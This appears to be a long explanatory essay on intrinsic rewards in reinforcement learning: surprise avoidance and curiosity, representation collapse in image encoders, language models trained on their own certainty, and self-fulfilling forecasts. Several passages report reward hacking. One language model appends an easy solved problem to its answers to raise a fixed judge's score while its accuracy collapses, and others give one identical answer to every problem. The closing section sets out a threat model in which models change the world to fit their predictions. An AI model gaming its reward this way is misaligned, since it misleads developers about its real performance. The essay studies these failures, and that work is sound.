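Another of the worlds, *HauntedHouse*, tests the claim that a far-sighted surprise-minimiser will explore. Enemies chase the agent but can't follow it into a safe room on the far side of the map. The doors on the way move between episodes, so looking for them increases surprise at first, but the safe room later reduces it by more than the search added.

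The agent trained only to avoid surprise did not explore enough to discover this. When Berseth and colleagues added a bonus for visiting rarely seen places, it learned to search for the doors and accepted more surprise early on in return for much less later. Over a long horizon, searching was already the better policy under the original reward, but the agent needed the bonus to learn it.

### From prediction error to learning progress

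Schmidhuber proposed two kinds of curiosity in 1991. The first rewards the agent for *prediction error*, so it goes where its predictions are bad. The second rewards *learning progress*, the amount by which its predictions improve. The difference matters a great deal in a world where some things are random, because bad predictions about those things can't be improved by learning.

As with the bent coin, learning can remove the part of average surprisal that comes from the model's mistakes, but not the entropy of the source. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines surprise as only the removable part. An agent can't measure this directly because it doesn't know the true odds, so the paper tests two substitutes, surprisal and learning progress. Surprisal did well across many tasks, even though it also includes the entropy.

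Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to filter out irrelevant changes in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). One network learns a compact description of what the agent sees by guessing, from two successive views, which action the agent took between them. A second network predicts the next description, and its error is the agent's reward. Drifting clouds, for example, don't help the first network guess the action, so the description can leave them out and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

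#### Curiosity without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) rewarded agents only for prediction error in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents received no reward for points and no signal that an episode had ended. They still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used the kind of descriptions that Pathak and colleagues used, and in 70% when the descriptions came from an untrained network. One agent got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When a curious agent controlled both sides in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the game software broke.

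Curiosity also kept the agents alive. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so they earned little reward there. The surprise-avoiding agents in *Doom* got themselves killed because dying returned them to a predictable start.

Burda and colleagues suggest that the scores were good partly because game designers lead players from one novelty to the next. Their agents did worse than random play in some games, where seeking novelty had little to do with scoring. The study is therefore stronger evidence that rewarding prediction error can produce complicated behaviour than that it generally produces useful behaviour.

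#### The noisy television

If an agent is rewarded for prediction error and has a perfect model, its average reward equals the entropy of the source it observes. It should then seek out the most random source it can find and stay with it. This is called the *noisy-TV problem*. Burda and colleagues had not noticed it in ordinary games, so they built a test for it.

In one experiment, an agent started in a maze of nine rooms, in the room farthest from the goal, and earned 1 point for reaching it. Agents trained only on this reward never found the goal. With a curiosity reward added, they usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long enough training.

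The action-based filter does not solve this, because the agent's own button changes the picture, so the picture is a good clue to what the agent did. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, later showed how much this can reduce exploration, using a simulated car on a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, one extra control froze the car and replaced what the agent saw with random numbers.

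| Reward | Bins visited, no noise | Bins visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with the action-based filter | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in copying a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Hou and colleagues' learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The filtered agent lost most of its exploration to the noisy control. The learning-progress agent lost the least, although it explored less than two of the others without noise. Its lead over the disagreement agent in the noisy version is uncertain because each had only five runs and the learning-progress results varied widely.

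### The rewards in the three rooms

The three-room world separates these rewards cleanly. Suppose the agent already knows how each room works, and only the puzzle room's signal is unknown. Surprise avoidance subtracts the surprisal of each signal, prediction-error reward adds it, and learning progress pays for the fall in surprisal that comes from learning. The totals over ten looks, in bits, are:

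| Reward | Dark room | Static room | Puzzle room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise avoidance | 0 | −30 | −3 |
| Prediction error | 0 | +30 | +3 |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 | +3 |

The surprise-avoiding agent picks the dark room. The agent rewarded for prediction error can look at the puzzle once without losing any reward, but then it has to return to the static, where it gets 3 bits per step forever. The agent rewarded for learning progress goes to the puzzle room and gets all 3 bits of its reward on the first look. After that, every room gives it zero reward, so it has no reason to prefer any of them.

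Researchers have observed something like the first two results. The surprise-avoiding agent stood still in the maze. The noisy television hindered curious agents, but some escaped its effects, perhaps because reaching the goal in that maze also earned a point, whereas the static room here rewards only surprise. The prediction of "for ever" applies to an agent that has found the best policy for its reward, but real training may not reach that policy or may drift away from it.

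### Agents that switch direction

Since avoiding surprise works in restless worlds and seeking it works in quiet ones, Hugessen and colleagues built an agent that chooses between them. At the start of each episode, a simple learning rule picks a direction, favouring whichever has scored well so far while still occasionally trying the other. The score is the size of the agent's effect on the entropy of its states:

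score = |entropy with the agent − entropy with random actions| / entropy with random actions

For example, if random actions give an entropy of 10, a surprise-seeking agent that reaches 18 scores 0.8 and a surprise-avoiding agent that reaches 8 scores 0.2. The rule would therefore come to favour seeking. The idea is that an agent with a large effect on entropy must be controlling its world.

The switching agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and found the exit. In Tetris, it learned to avoid surprise and survived. On the large butterfly map, it chose to avoid surprise and caught more than half the butterflies. In the Atari game *Freeway*, it scored slightly higher than an agent that always sought surprise, while one that always avoided surprise scored nothing.

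On the small butterfly map, however, the agent chose to seek surprise and so avoided the butterflies. Random movement already caught most of them there, so catching the rest would have made little difference to entropy. On the large map, the agent also left the butterflies alone when they were very crowded, but it caught almost all of them when they were rare. The score measures how much the agent changes its world, and the change its designers want is sometimes the smaller one.

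In the three rooms, an agent that picks a room at random at every step sees signals with an entropy of about 2.40 bits. Seeking surprise can raise this to at most log₂ 9, about 3.17 bits, for a score of 0.32. Staying in the dark room lowers it to zero, for a score of 1. The switching agent should therefore learn to avoid surprise and stay in the dark room, although nobody has run this test. This means that the ability to switch does not guarantee that an agent will avoid a dark room.

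### Curiosity that noise does not hold

Hou and colleagues' method, *Learning Progress Monitoring*, uses two networks. The first predicts what the agent will see next. The second predicts how large the first network's error used to be in the same situation, before its latest round of training. The reward is

reward = expected log of the old error − log of the new error

If the error in one part of a maze was always 8 and is now 2, the reward is ln 8 − ln 2, about 1.39. In front of a noisy television, the error varies around the same level before and after training, so the reward averages about zero.

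The second network is needed because a single old error is unreliable under noise. Hou and colleagues prove that comparing the new model with only one earlier version can give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something. Using the expected error removes this problem, and the reward is then zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing, if the noise follows a bell curve and some further conditions hold.

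They used pictures of handwritten digits to test how quickly the reward fades. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, while a picture of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it gave higher rewards for the random digits. Another method, which rewards pictures that differ from earlier ones, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout.

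Novelty rewards share this weakness with prediction error. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) notes that noisy places reliably produce both novelty and prediction error, and that learning descriptions that filter out noise is still an open problem. One common novelty reward is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how often the agent has already seen an observation. In the three-room world, an agent that started counting from zero would earn about 4.4 in total (1 + 0.71 + 0.58 + …) from eight looks at the solved puzzle, and 8 from eight looks at the static if each signal came up once. The reward eventually fades in both rooms, but more slowly in the one with static, where there is nothing to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent earns a prediction-based reward for keeping a random display switched on, although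 it already knows that the display is random. Making the agent more patient does not change its preference.

The choice of observation can matter as much as the reward formula. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid of 900 cells, half of which always show the same picture while the other half show a new random picture at each visit. It tests a novelty reward in two forms, one based on the agent's position and one based on the picture. In a cell with random pictures, the position-based reward should fade after enough visits because the position stays the same, but the picture-based reward should persist because the picture is always new.

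Some agents do cope well with noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that an agent rewarded using a learned representation of which states tend to follow one another covered an entire 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region. The noise therefore did not trap the agent, though the agent may still have spent longer in front of it than necessary.

### When there is nothing left to learn

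*A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic rewards by whether the agent's past experience affects them. An extrinsic reward for reaching an exit stays the same on every visit. An intrinsic reward depends on what the agent has already seen or learned, so the reward for reaching that exit can be large at first and later fall to zero.

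Furutanpey and Dustdar observed what happens then. They trained several agents in the still maze and in a world with butterflies, using the same settings for both. Their own agent's reward is based on the following objective, with an adjustable weight λ:

value of an action = expected information gain − λ × randomness of what follows

The first term makes the agent explore what it doesn't know. As it learns, that term shrinks to zero, and the second term then makes it prefer predictable results. In the three rooms, with λ = 0.5, the first look at the puzzle scores 3 bits, the dark room 0 and the static −1.5. Once the agent has solved the puzzle, that room also scores 0. The agent would therefore avoid the static but have no reason to leave the dark room if it entered it.

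At its best, this agent reached the maze's exit in 79% of episodes, but by the end of training it did so in 4%. Every other intrinsically rewarded agent that had learned to reach the exit also stopped doing so. An agent rewarded for reaching the exit was still reaching it every time in 14 of its 15 runs.

Furutanpey and Dustdar had predicted this decline, because an agent that has learned the maze gains nothing from another trip to the exit. The task-rewarded agent's results make it less likely that unstable training caused the decline. But the experiment doesn't show where the other agents went. An agent with no reward left to earn could do almost anything, including walk around at random, so it would be wrong to count all of them as having found a dark room.

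The new objective also did only slightly better than an older method in the butterfly world. Its agent caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 3.26 for an agent rewarded for its error in copying a fixed random network. At its best, the agent using the older method reached the maze exit in every episode. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute the older method's success partly to the even level of noise in these worlds.

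Reaching a new place can revive an agent's curiosity. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, Hou and colleagues saw their agent's learning reward fall as the agent ran out of things to learn. After about 20 million steps, the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen before, and the reward rose sharply. The agent then began to score. An agent in a closed maze can't recover this way because it has nowhere new to reach once its reward has faded.

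### Adding a task reward

Designers usually add an intrinsic reward to a task reward instead of relying on it alone:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The weight β determines whether the task reward or the curiosity reward guides the agent when they conflict. Suppose the puzzle room gives 1 unit of task reward per step, which is all the agent earns there once it has solved the puzzle. An agent that is also rewarded for prediction error earns 3β per step from the static, so it stays with the static whenever β is greater than 1/3. A reward for learning progress helps the agent explore too, but the agent earns none of it from the static, so it stays in the puzzle room at any positive β.

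Suppose instead that the task reward of 1 comes from the static room. A surprise-avoiding agent earns 1 − 3β there and 0 in the dark room, so it enters the static room only if the surprise weight β is less than 1/3. The agent therefore leaves the dark room for a task only when the reward exceeds the penalty for the surprise involved.

Giving curiosity or surprise avoidance a modest weight in the reward has often helped. Burda and colleagues gave curiosity a weight of 0.01 in five Atari games where points are rare, and it improved the score in four of them. Berseth and colleagues added surprise avoidance to the reward for walking, and their humanoid learned faster and fell less often. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added it to the reward for an agent that sets energy prices. The best weight was about 0.12, and energy use became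 steadier. The designers wanted steady energy use and an upright humanoid, but the same addition would hinder an agent whose task requires trying unfamiliar things.

A task reward also can't help an agent that never finds it, like the agents without curiosity in the nine-room maze. A surprise-avoiding agent would be even less likely to find the reward there, because it would have a reason to stay in the first room. The designer would need to give such an agent some curiosity, start it closer to the goal or reward it for progress along the way.

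## Models that make their own training signal trivial

The surprise-avoiding agents could not change how their designers measured surprise, so they had to reduce it by standing still, catching butterflies or losing the game. Some models can bring their prediction error to zero without acting, because training also changes what they have to predict. An image model can do this by changing how it represents pictures internally. A language model can do something similar by becoming more confident in its own answers.

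### Predicting a code instead of a picture

A model that predicts the hidden part of a photograph pixel by pixel has to predict details that hardly matter, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. Many researchers therefore train models to predict a *code*, a list of numbers that a neural network called an *encoder* computes from the picture. A typical method makes two altered copies of each picture, by cropping it and distorting its colours, and adjusts the encoder until both copies have similar codes. If both copies show the same dog, the code should come to describe the dog and not the cropping.

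If x and x′ are the two copies and f is the encoder, the simplest training loss is

loss = the average squared distance between f(x) and f(x′)

A squared distance can't be negative, so the lowest possible loss is zero. An encoder that gives every picture the code 5 reaches zero loss, because 5 − 5 = 0 for every pair, but its codes contain no information about the pictures. Researchers call this *representation collapse*. Adding a *predictor*, a second network that predicts one copy's code from the other's, does not rule out collapse, because the predictor can learn to output 5 every time.

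In the three-room world, an encoder that gave all eight static signals the same code would lower the entropy of what the agent has to predict from 3 bits per step to 0, even though the static itself would not change. A model that predicts pixels can't lower the entropy this way, because its learning doesn't change the pixels.

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) distinguishes this complete collapse from *dimensional collapse*, in which the codes vary in only a few ways. For example, a code might consist of 100 numbers that are always equal to one another. It would differ between pictures but hold no more information than a single number.

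### Keeping the codes apart

*Contrastive* methods also compare different pictures and make their codes less similar. A constant code does badly because it is the same for a dog and a teapot. The drawback is that these methods need many comparisons. Chen and He (2020) note in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* that SimCLR, a well-known contrastive method, needs to process thousands of pictures at a time to work well.

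Another method, BYOL, doesn't compare different pictures with each other. One network learns to predict the codes of a second, the *target network*, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first network's weights. Training also blocks the *gradient*, the calculation of how to adjust each weight to lower the loss, from passing through the target. Each gradient update therefore moves the first network's predictions towards the target's codes without directly changing the target.

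Chen and He tested which part of this prevents collapse. They removed the slow averaging, so both copies of a picture went through the same encoder, but kept the predictor and the blocked gradient. To measure how useful the codes were, they froze the encoder and trained a simple classifier to sort its codes into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The classifier was right 67.7% of the time. When they unblocked the gradient and changed nothing else, the loss fell almost immediately to its lowest possible value, and the classifier's accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

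An accuracy of 0.1% could also mean that training had failed, so Chen and He checked how much the codes varied between pictures and found no variation. When the researchers gave the predictor random weights and never trained it, accuracy was also low, at 1.5%, but the loss stayed high, so that failure was not a collapse.

Removing the predictor also brought accuracy down to 0.1%, even with the gradient blocked. An example with two codes, 1 and 3, shows why. Without blocking, training moves the 1 up and the 3 down until they meet. With blocking, training holds the 3 fixed while it moves the 1 up, then holds the 1 fixed while it moves the 3 down. The steps are half as large, but the codes still meet. A trained predictor breaks this symmetry because the loss no longer compares the two codes directly.

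Blocking the gradient usually keeps training from reaching a constant code, but it is hard to rely on because such a code would still get a perfect score under the loss. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (2022) reports that small networks trained on large datasets are likely to collapse even with the gradient blocked.

#### A penalty for sameness

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, changed the loss itself so that a constant code would score badly. Their loss has three parts:

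loss = 25 × distance + 25 × lack of variety + 1 × redundancy

The distance is the squared distance defined earlier. The lack of variety is how far each number's standard deviation over a batch of pictures falls below 1, averaged over all the numbers in the code. The redundancy is how much the numbers in the code rise and fall together. Both penalties apply separately to the two sets of codes.

A constant code has zero distance and redundancy, but its lack of variety is 0.99 for each set (a small constant in the formula keeps it just below 1). Its loss is therefore 25 × (0.99 + 0.99) = 49.5, whereas the original loss would have been zero. The penalty discourages standard deviations below 1 but doesn't limit how far they can rise above it.

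A penalty like this can still fail if its gradient is too weak. Bardes and colleagues warn against using the variance, the square of the standard deviation. When the codes are nearly equal, a small change in one of them hardly affects the variance, so training barely pushes them away from collapse.

They also added their penalties to other methods and removed parts of those methods. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after a short training run:

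| Method | No penalty | Variety penalty | Variety and redundancy penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 69.3% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| Chen and He's method | 67.9% | 68.1% | 67.6% |
| Chen and He's method without predictor or normalisation | collapse | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| VICReg | collapse | 57.5% | 68.6% |

The variety penalty is enough to prevent complete collapse. In VICReg, the redundancy penalty adds 11 points, presumably because it stops the encoder from encoding the same information more than once. Bardes and colleagues suspected from BYOL's slight gain that its codes were still collapsing, but very slowly.

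#### Where the problem stands

By 2025, image models relied on so many safeguards that Balestriero and LeCun compared designing them to Whac-A-Mole. Their method, LeJEPA, uses only one. They prove that, for a broad range of later tasks, the best codes form an *isotropic Gaussian*, a cloud that follows the same bell curve in every direction. During training, LeJEPA projects the codes onto random directions and penalises any departure from that curve. If the model gives every image the same code, the codes form a single point and are penalised in every direction.

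LeJEPA needs no target network and no blocked gradient. It trained stably on more than 60 network designs, and a large one reached 79% on ImageNet. Its loss tracks how useful the codes are, whereas in Chen and He's experiment a useless encoder reached the lowest possible loss. In the terms used earlier for tension, VICReg sets a minimum level of variety and LeJEPA sets a target for the whole distribution. Without these additions, their objectives would only push error toward zero.

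The older remedies are still in use. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, learns from video by predicting the codes of hidden parts, and it uses a slowly updated target network like BYOL's. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) extends VICReg by bringing its codes closer to a Gaussian distribution. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) addresses the harder question of what the codes capture once they no longer collapse.

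Collapse can also develop late, when training seems to be going well. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) describes a small network that learned to match handwritten digits with codes for their labels. Without a blocked gradient, the codes for different labels kept moving closer together after the network had learned the task. Blocking the gradient kept the codes apart and accuracy high, but the loss did not fall as far, so someone judging by the loss alone would have preferred the collapsing network.

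### Rewarding a language model for being certain

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. To improve a model at mathematics or programming, developers often use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems with known solutions. These solutions are expensive to collect and unavailable for unsolved problems. In 2025, several groups tried rewarding models for their own certainty, on the theory that a capable model is more often right when it is sure.

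Suppose a model gives answer A to a problem 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. The entropy of its answers is

−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97 bits

One way to reward certainty is to sample many answers and reward those that agree with the majority. He, Zuo and colleagues show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) that the ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. If A is the majority answer and the factor is 2, the odds of A go from 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12. Its probability rises to 75%, 86% and 92%, and the entropy falls to 0.81, 0.59 and 0.39 bits. Real updates move only part of the way, but He and colleagues prove that if A stays the majority answer and each update raises its probability, that probability still approaches 1, and the entropy therefore approaches 0.

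The calculation is the same whether or not A is correct. If A is correct, the model's accuracy on this problem rises from 60% to 100%, and if B is correct, it falls from 40% to 0%.

This can still raise average accuracy over many problems without teaching the model any mathematics. Suppose the model splits 60 to 40 between two answers on each of 100 problems, and the majority answer is right on 70 of them and the minority answer on the other 30. Its average accuracy is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% before training and 70% once it always gives the majority answer. If the majority answer were right on only 40 problems, accuracy would fall from 48% to 40%.

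#### Early gains

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained models with 7 billion parameters on 60,000 mathematics and programming problems without the answers. They rewarded only low entropy, summed over the tokens of each response. On five mathematics tests, the average score rose from 24.9% to 42.9%. Two standard methods that used the correct answers reached 42.1% and 43.9%.

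The method did much less for Llama-3.1-8B, raising its average on the same tests from 19.6% to 19.9%, while training with correct answers raised it to 25.6%. The method also barely helped a Qwen model predict whether a given person would agree with a statement, moving accuracy from 65.9% to 66.3% at best. Agarwal and colleagues explain both results by saying that confidence helps only where it correlates with being correct. They stopped their reinforcement-learning runs early based on results on a separate set of problems, so their scores don't show what longer training would have done.

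*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses a different measure, *self-certainty*, as the reward. Self-certainty measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over its whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a split of 60 to 40 scores 0.03 bits, 90 to 10 scores 0.74 and 99 to 1 scores 2.33. Unlike entropy, which can't fall below zero, self-certainty has no upper limit, so a model can always increase its reward by becoming more certain.

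Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared it with one that received rewards for correct answers:

| Test | Before training | Rewarded for correct answers | Rewarded for self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |

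The model trained on self-certainty did slightly worse at mathematics but better at programming, which neither model had practised.

Some of the improvement in these studies has little to do with reasoning. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%, mostly because it stopped answering chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also attributes its largest gains to models that had struggled to follow instructions, though models without this problem improved too.

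The small amount of training needed also suggests that the models mostly learned to use what they already had. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, presented in 2026, reports substantial gains from about ten updates on a single problem, with no answer supplied. The opposite reward can also work. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines a case in which rewarding a small Qwen mathematics model for *higher* entropy, with no reward for correct answers, raised its MATH500 score by about 27%. A rise in a Qwen model's score is therefore weak evidence that certainty in particular helped it.

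#### Later failures

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. They sampled 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that matched the most common one. When they trained on 17,398 difficult problems, accuracy on separate tests rose about as fast as it did when the reward was based on the correct answers, peaked after 400 to 600 updates, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

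A model that always answers 5 always agrees with itself, so this policy is optimal for the reward, as Shafayat and colleagues point out. The encoder that gives every picture the code 5 uses the same solution.

He and colleagues then tested whether better settings could prevent this. They compared five rewards for certainty on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and tuned each one separately. Every method helped at first and later did harm, and even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 updates. The rewards failed in different ways:

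- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35, and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003.
- Rewarding low average entropy per token led to repetition, since a phrase that the model has just repeated several times is easy to continue.
- Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, but declined as well.

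To see what happened to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. The most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

Later work has also found that a model's confidence can rise without its accuracy improving. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes an Intuitor model whose average self-certainty rose from 93.74 at the model's best point to 101.60 at the end of training. In the paper's example, the final model checked its work repeatedly and still got the answer wrong.

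#### What delays or prevents collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance collapses. Shafayat and colleagues found that a set of problems with known answers, 1% of the training set, was enough to identify when performance peaked. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse considerably.

Small training sets are safer still. In He and colleagues' experiments, models trained on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for 600 updates, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. With few problems, a model can become certain of each answer separately, after which its reward can't rise further. With thousands, giving the same answer to all of them may be easier. A model trained on 32 problems, nearly all of which it had answered wrongly, still improved on other tests, so becoming more certain can help elsewhere even when the answers are wrong.

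Keeping the source of the reward fixed had opposite effects in two studies. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on every problem and used those answers as the targets throughout, which made training much more stable. Zhao and colleagues used the original model as a fixed judge of self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add an easy, already solved problem to the end of its response, which raised its score while its accuracy collapsed. The results probably differ because fixed targets reward only a matching answer, while a fixed judge scores any text it receives. A judge that changed along with the model did not have this weakness in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, but the later results with Intuitor suggest that updating the judge only delays the problem.

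A more promising remedy is to have the model check something that doesn't depend on its confidence. He and colleagues tried this with a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with arithmetic. A model rewarded according to its own checks briefly learned to exploit them, then recovered and kept improving.

He et al. also found that models that took longer to collapse gained more from later training with correct answers, so a short training run without any answers can help a developer choose which model to train.

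### Losing variety while learning the right answers

Language models also lose entropy when developers reward them only for correct answers, but for a different reason. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and B is correct. Rewarding correct answers first raises the entropy from 0.97 bits to 1, when the two answers are equally likely, then lowers it to 0 as the model settles on B. Rewarding certainty would lower the entropy from the start, and the model would settle on A. Both models end with the same entropy, so low entropy alone doesn't show which reward a developer used or whether the model is right.

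*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, measured this loss in eleven models. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. The researchers fitted the relation between entropy H and performance R with a simple curve:

R = −a × e^H + b

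Here a and b are constants for a given model and task. When H reaches zero, R equals b − a, and the curve predicts no further improvement.

In reinforcement learning, a model's loss of entropy can reinforce itself. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical training guide, explains that rewarding successful answers makes them more likely, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes to learn from. Rewarding a rare answer raises entropy, but in practice most rewards go to answers that were already likely, which lowers it. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models that lose more entropy also become worse at judging how likely they are to be right.

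Part of the drop in entropy comes from the training algorithm. Common algorithms limit how much one update can raise or lower a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the limit on increases lowers entropy, while the limit on decreases raises it.

Cui and colleagues restricted the updates for the tokens that reduced entropy most. On seven mathematics tests, the better version of this method raised the average score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 38.6% to 40.6%, according to verl's *Recipe* (2025), their summary in the documentation of the training software verl. Certainty is a by-product of this kind of training, and models learn more when something limits it. If the reward were for certainty, the same restriction would work against the objective.

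### Whether collapse is a dark room

Like an agent in a dark room, a collapsed encoder gets a perfect score without gaining any information, but it takes no actions and the pictures it receives are as varied as before. The optimiser produces the constant code by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights to lower the loss. The network doesn't need to represent low loss as a goal for this to happen. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, collapse is evidence about the base objective but not about a mesa-objective.

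Collapse can therefore also affect systems that cannot reach a dark room, such as the weather-forecasting program described earlier. If its makers scored it on predicting its own codes, it could assign the same code to every day and never make an error.

Collapse would also remove a mobile agent's reason to look for a dark room. If its encoder gave every signal the same code, the agent would already need 0 bits per step to encode the signals in the static room, so it could stay there. A designer who sees such an agent sitting still should therefore check its codes before concluding that it prefers quiet places.

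Language models trained on certainty are a closer match to the dark-room problem, because each token they write is an action that can earn reward. Even so, a model can come to give one answer to every problem without aiming to make its task easier. Training reinforces answers that agree with the model's other answers, and agreement is highest when they are all the same.

The model that added a solved problem to its responses comes closest to walking into a dark room, since it filled part of the text with material that was easy to be certain about. It may have done this once by chance and repeated it because it raised the score, without any general preference for easy text. Researchers could test this by changing the judge so that added problems no longer raised the score, much as they could test the three-room agent by swapping the doors. They could then see whether the model found another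 kind of easy text or kept adding solved problems.

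## Whether language models act to make their inputs predictable

The language model that added solved problems to its responses was rewarded for certainty, which most language models never are. But all language models first go through *pretraining*, in which developers adjust a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of existing text. If predictors in general drift towards whatever is easy to predict, the drift should be visible in language models.

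### What pretraining can lower

The pretraining loss is the average surprisal of the token that actually comes next. Let f(x) be how often token x follows a given piece of text, and p(x) the probability that the model gives it. The surprisal of x then splits into two parts:

−log₂ p(x) = −log₂ f(x) + log₂ [f(x) / p(x)]

Averaging both sides over the tokens that actually occur gives

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

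The model that gave heads and tails equal probability for the bent coin had a loss of 1 bit, made up of 0.47 bits of entropy and 0.53 bits of divergence, and training can remove only the divergence.

During pretraining, a language model can't lower the entropy of its input text because it can't change the text, just as a weather-forecasting program can't change the weather. Whatever the model predicts, the training program supplies the token that the original writer used.

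A pretrained network might still tend to choose predictable text if given the chance. Pretraining wouldn't reveal this tendency, because a network with it and one without it would have the same loss. Pretraining also gives no reason to expect the tendency, since it would never lower the loss.

When people use a language model, its output affects its later input. Each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, and users reply to what it has written. In ordinary use, however, its weights stay fixed, so a run of easy predictions doesn't reinforce the output that led to it. A preference for predictable input can develop only if the consequences of the model's output affect its training.

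### Forecasts that make themselves come true

*Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that becomes more likely because someone made it. The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term in 1948, illustrated it with a bank run. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, applied the idea to machines in his story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019), about a device built to predict whatever its users ask about.

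Suppose a trusted forecaster publishes the chance that each of many shaky banks will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and 10% of the banks fail. If it is 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw their money and 99% fail. Forecasts of 10% and 99% are therefore both accurate, but the average surprisal is 0.47 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second. A forecaster scored on surprisal does better by publishing 99%, which causes nearly all the banks to fail.

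Whether a machine learns to do this depends on how it learns. A machine that only corrects its forecasts to match what happened will stay at 10% if it starts there, because it has no error to correct, but one that tries both forecasts and keeps the better-scoring one will settle on 99%.

A machine can also arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without trying it out. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that the machine doesn't need to identify the forecast as its own. It only has to assume that some predictor exists whose forecasts always seem to come true, and to revise its account of the future until the account is consistent. If it starts with a 60% chance that a bank will fail, it infers that depositors will panic, raises the forecast to 99%, and finds that 99% is consistent with the panic. If it starts with 20%, it ends at 10%. This procedure finds forecasts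 that are consistent with their own effects, but it has no bias towards the more predictable ones.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, made the case that language models could develop a bias of this kind. They treat a model's outputs as actions in the sense of active inference. Models already affect the world when people publish their text, carry out their plans, connect them to other software or pick up ideas from them. What the models mostly lack is a way to perceive the results. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to supply one, each faster than the one before:

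1. Developers train the next model on web text that includes the present model's output.
2. They fine-tune later versions on conversations that users had with earlier ones.
3. They update the model continuously from its own outputs and the users' replies.

They expected commercial pressure to lead developers to close the loop, and predicted that this would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents. One of their conditions is that each model be similar enough to its predecessor to identify with it.

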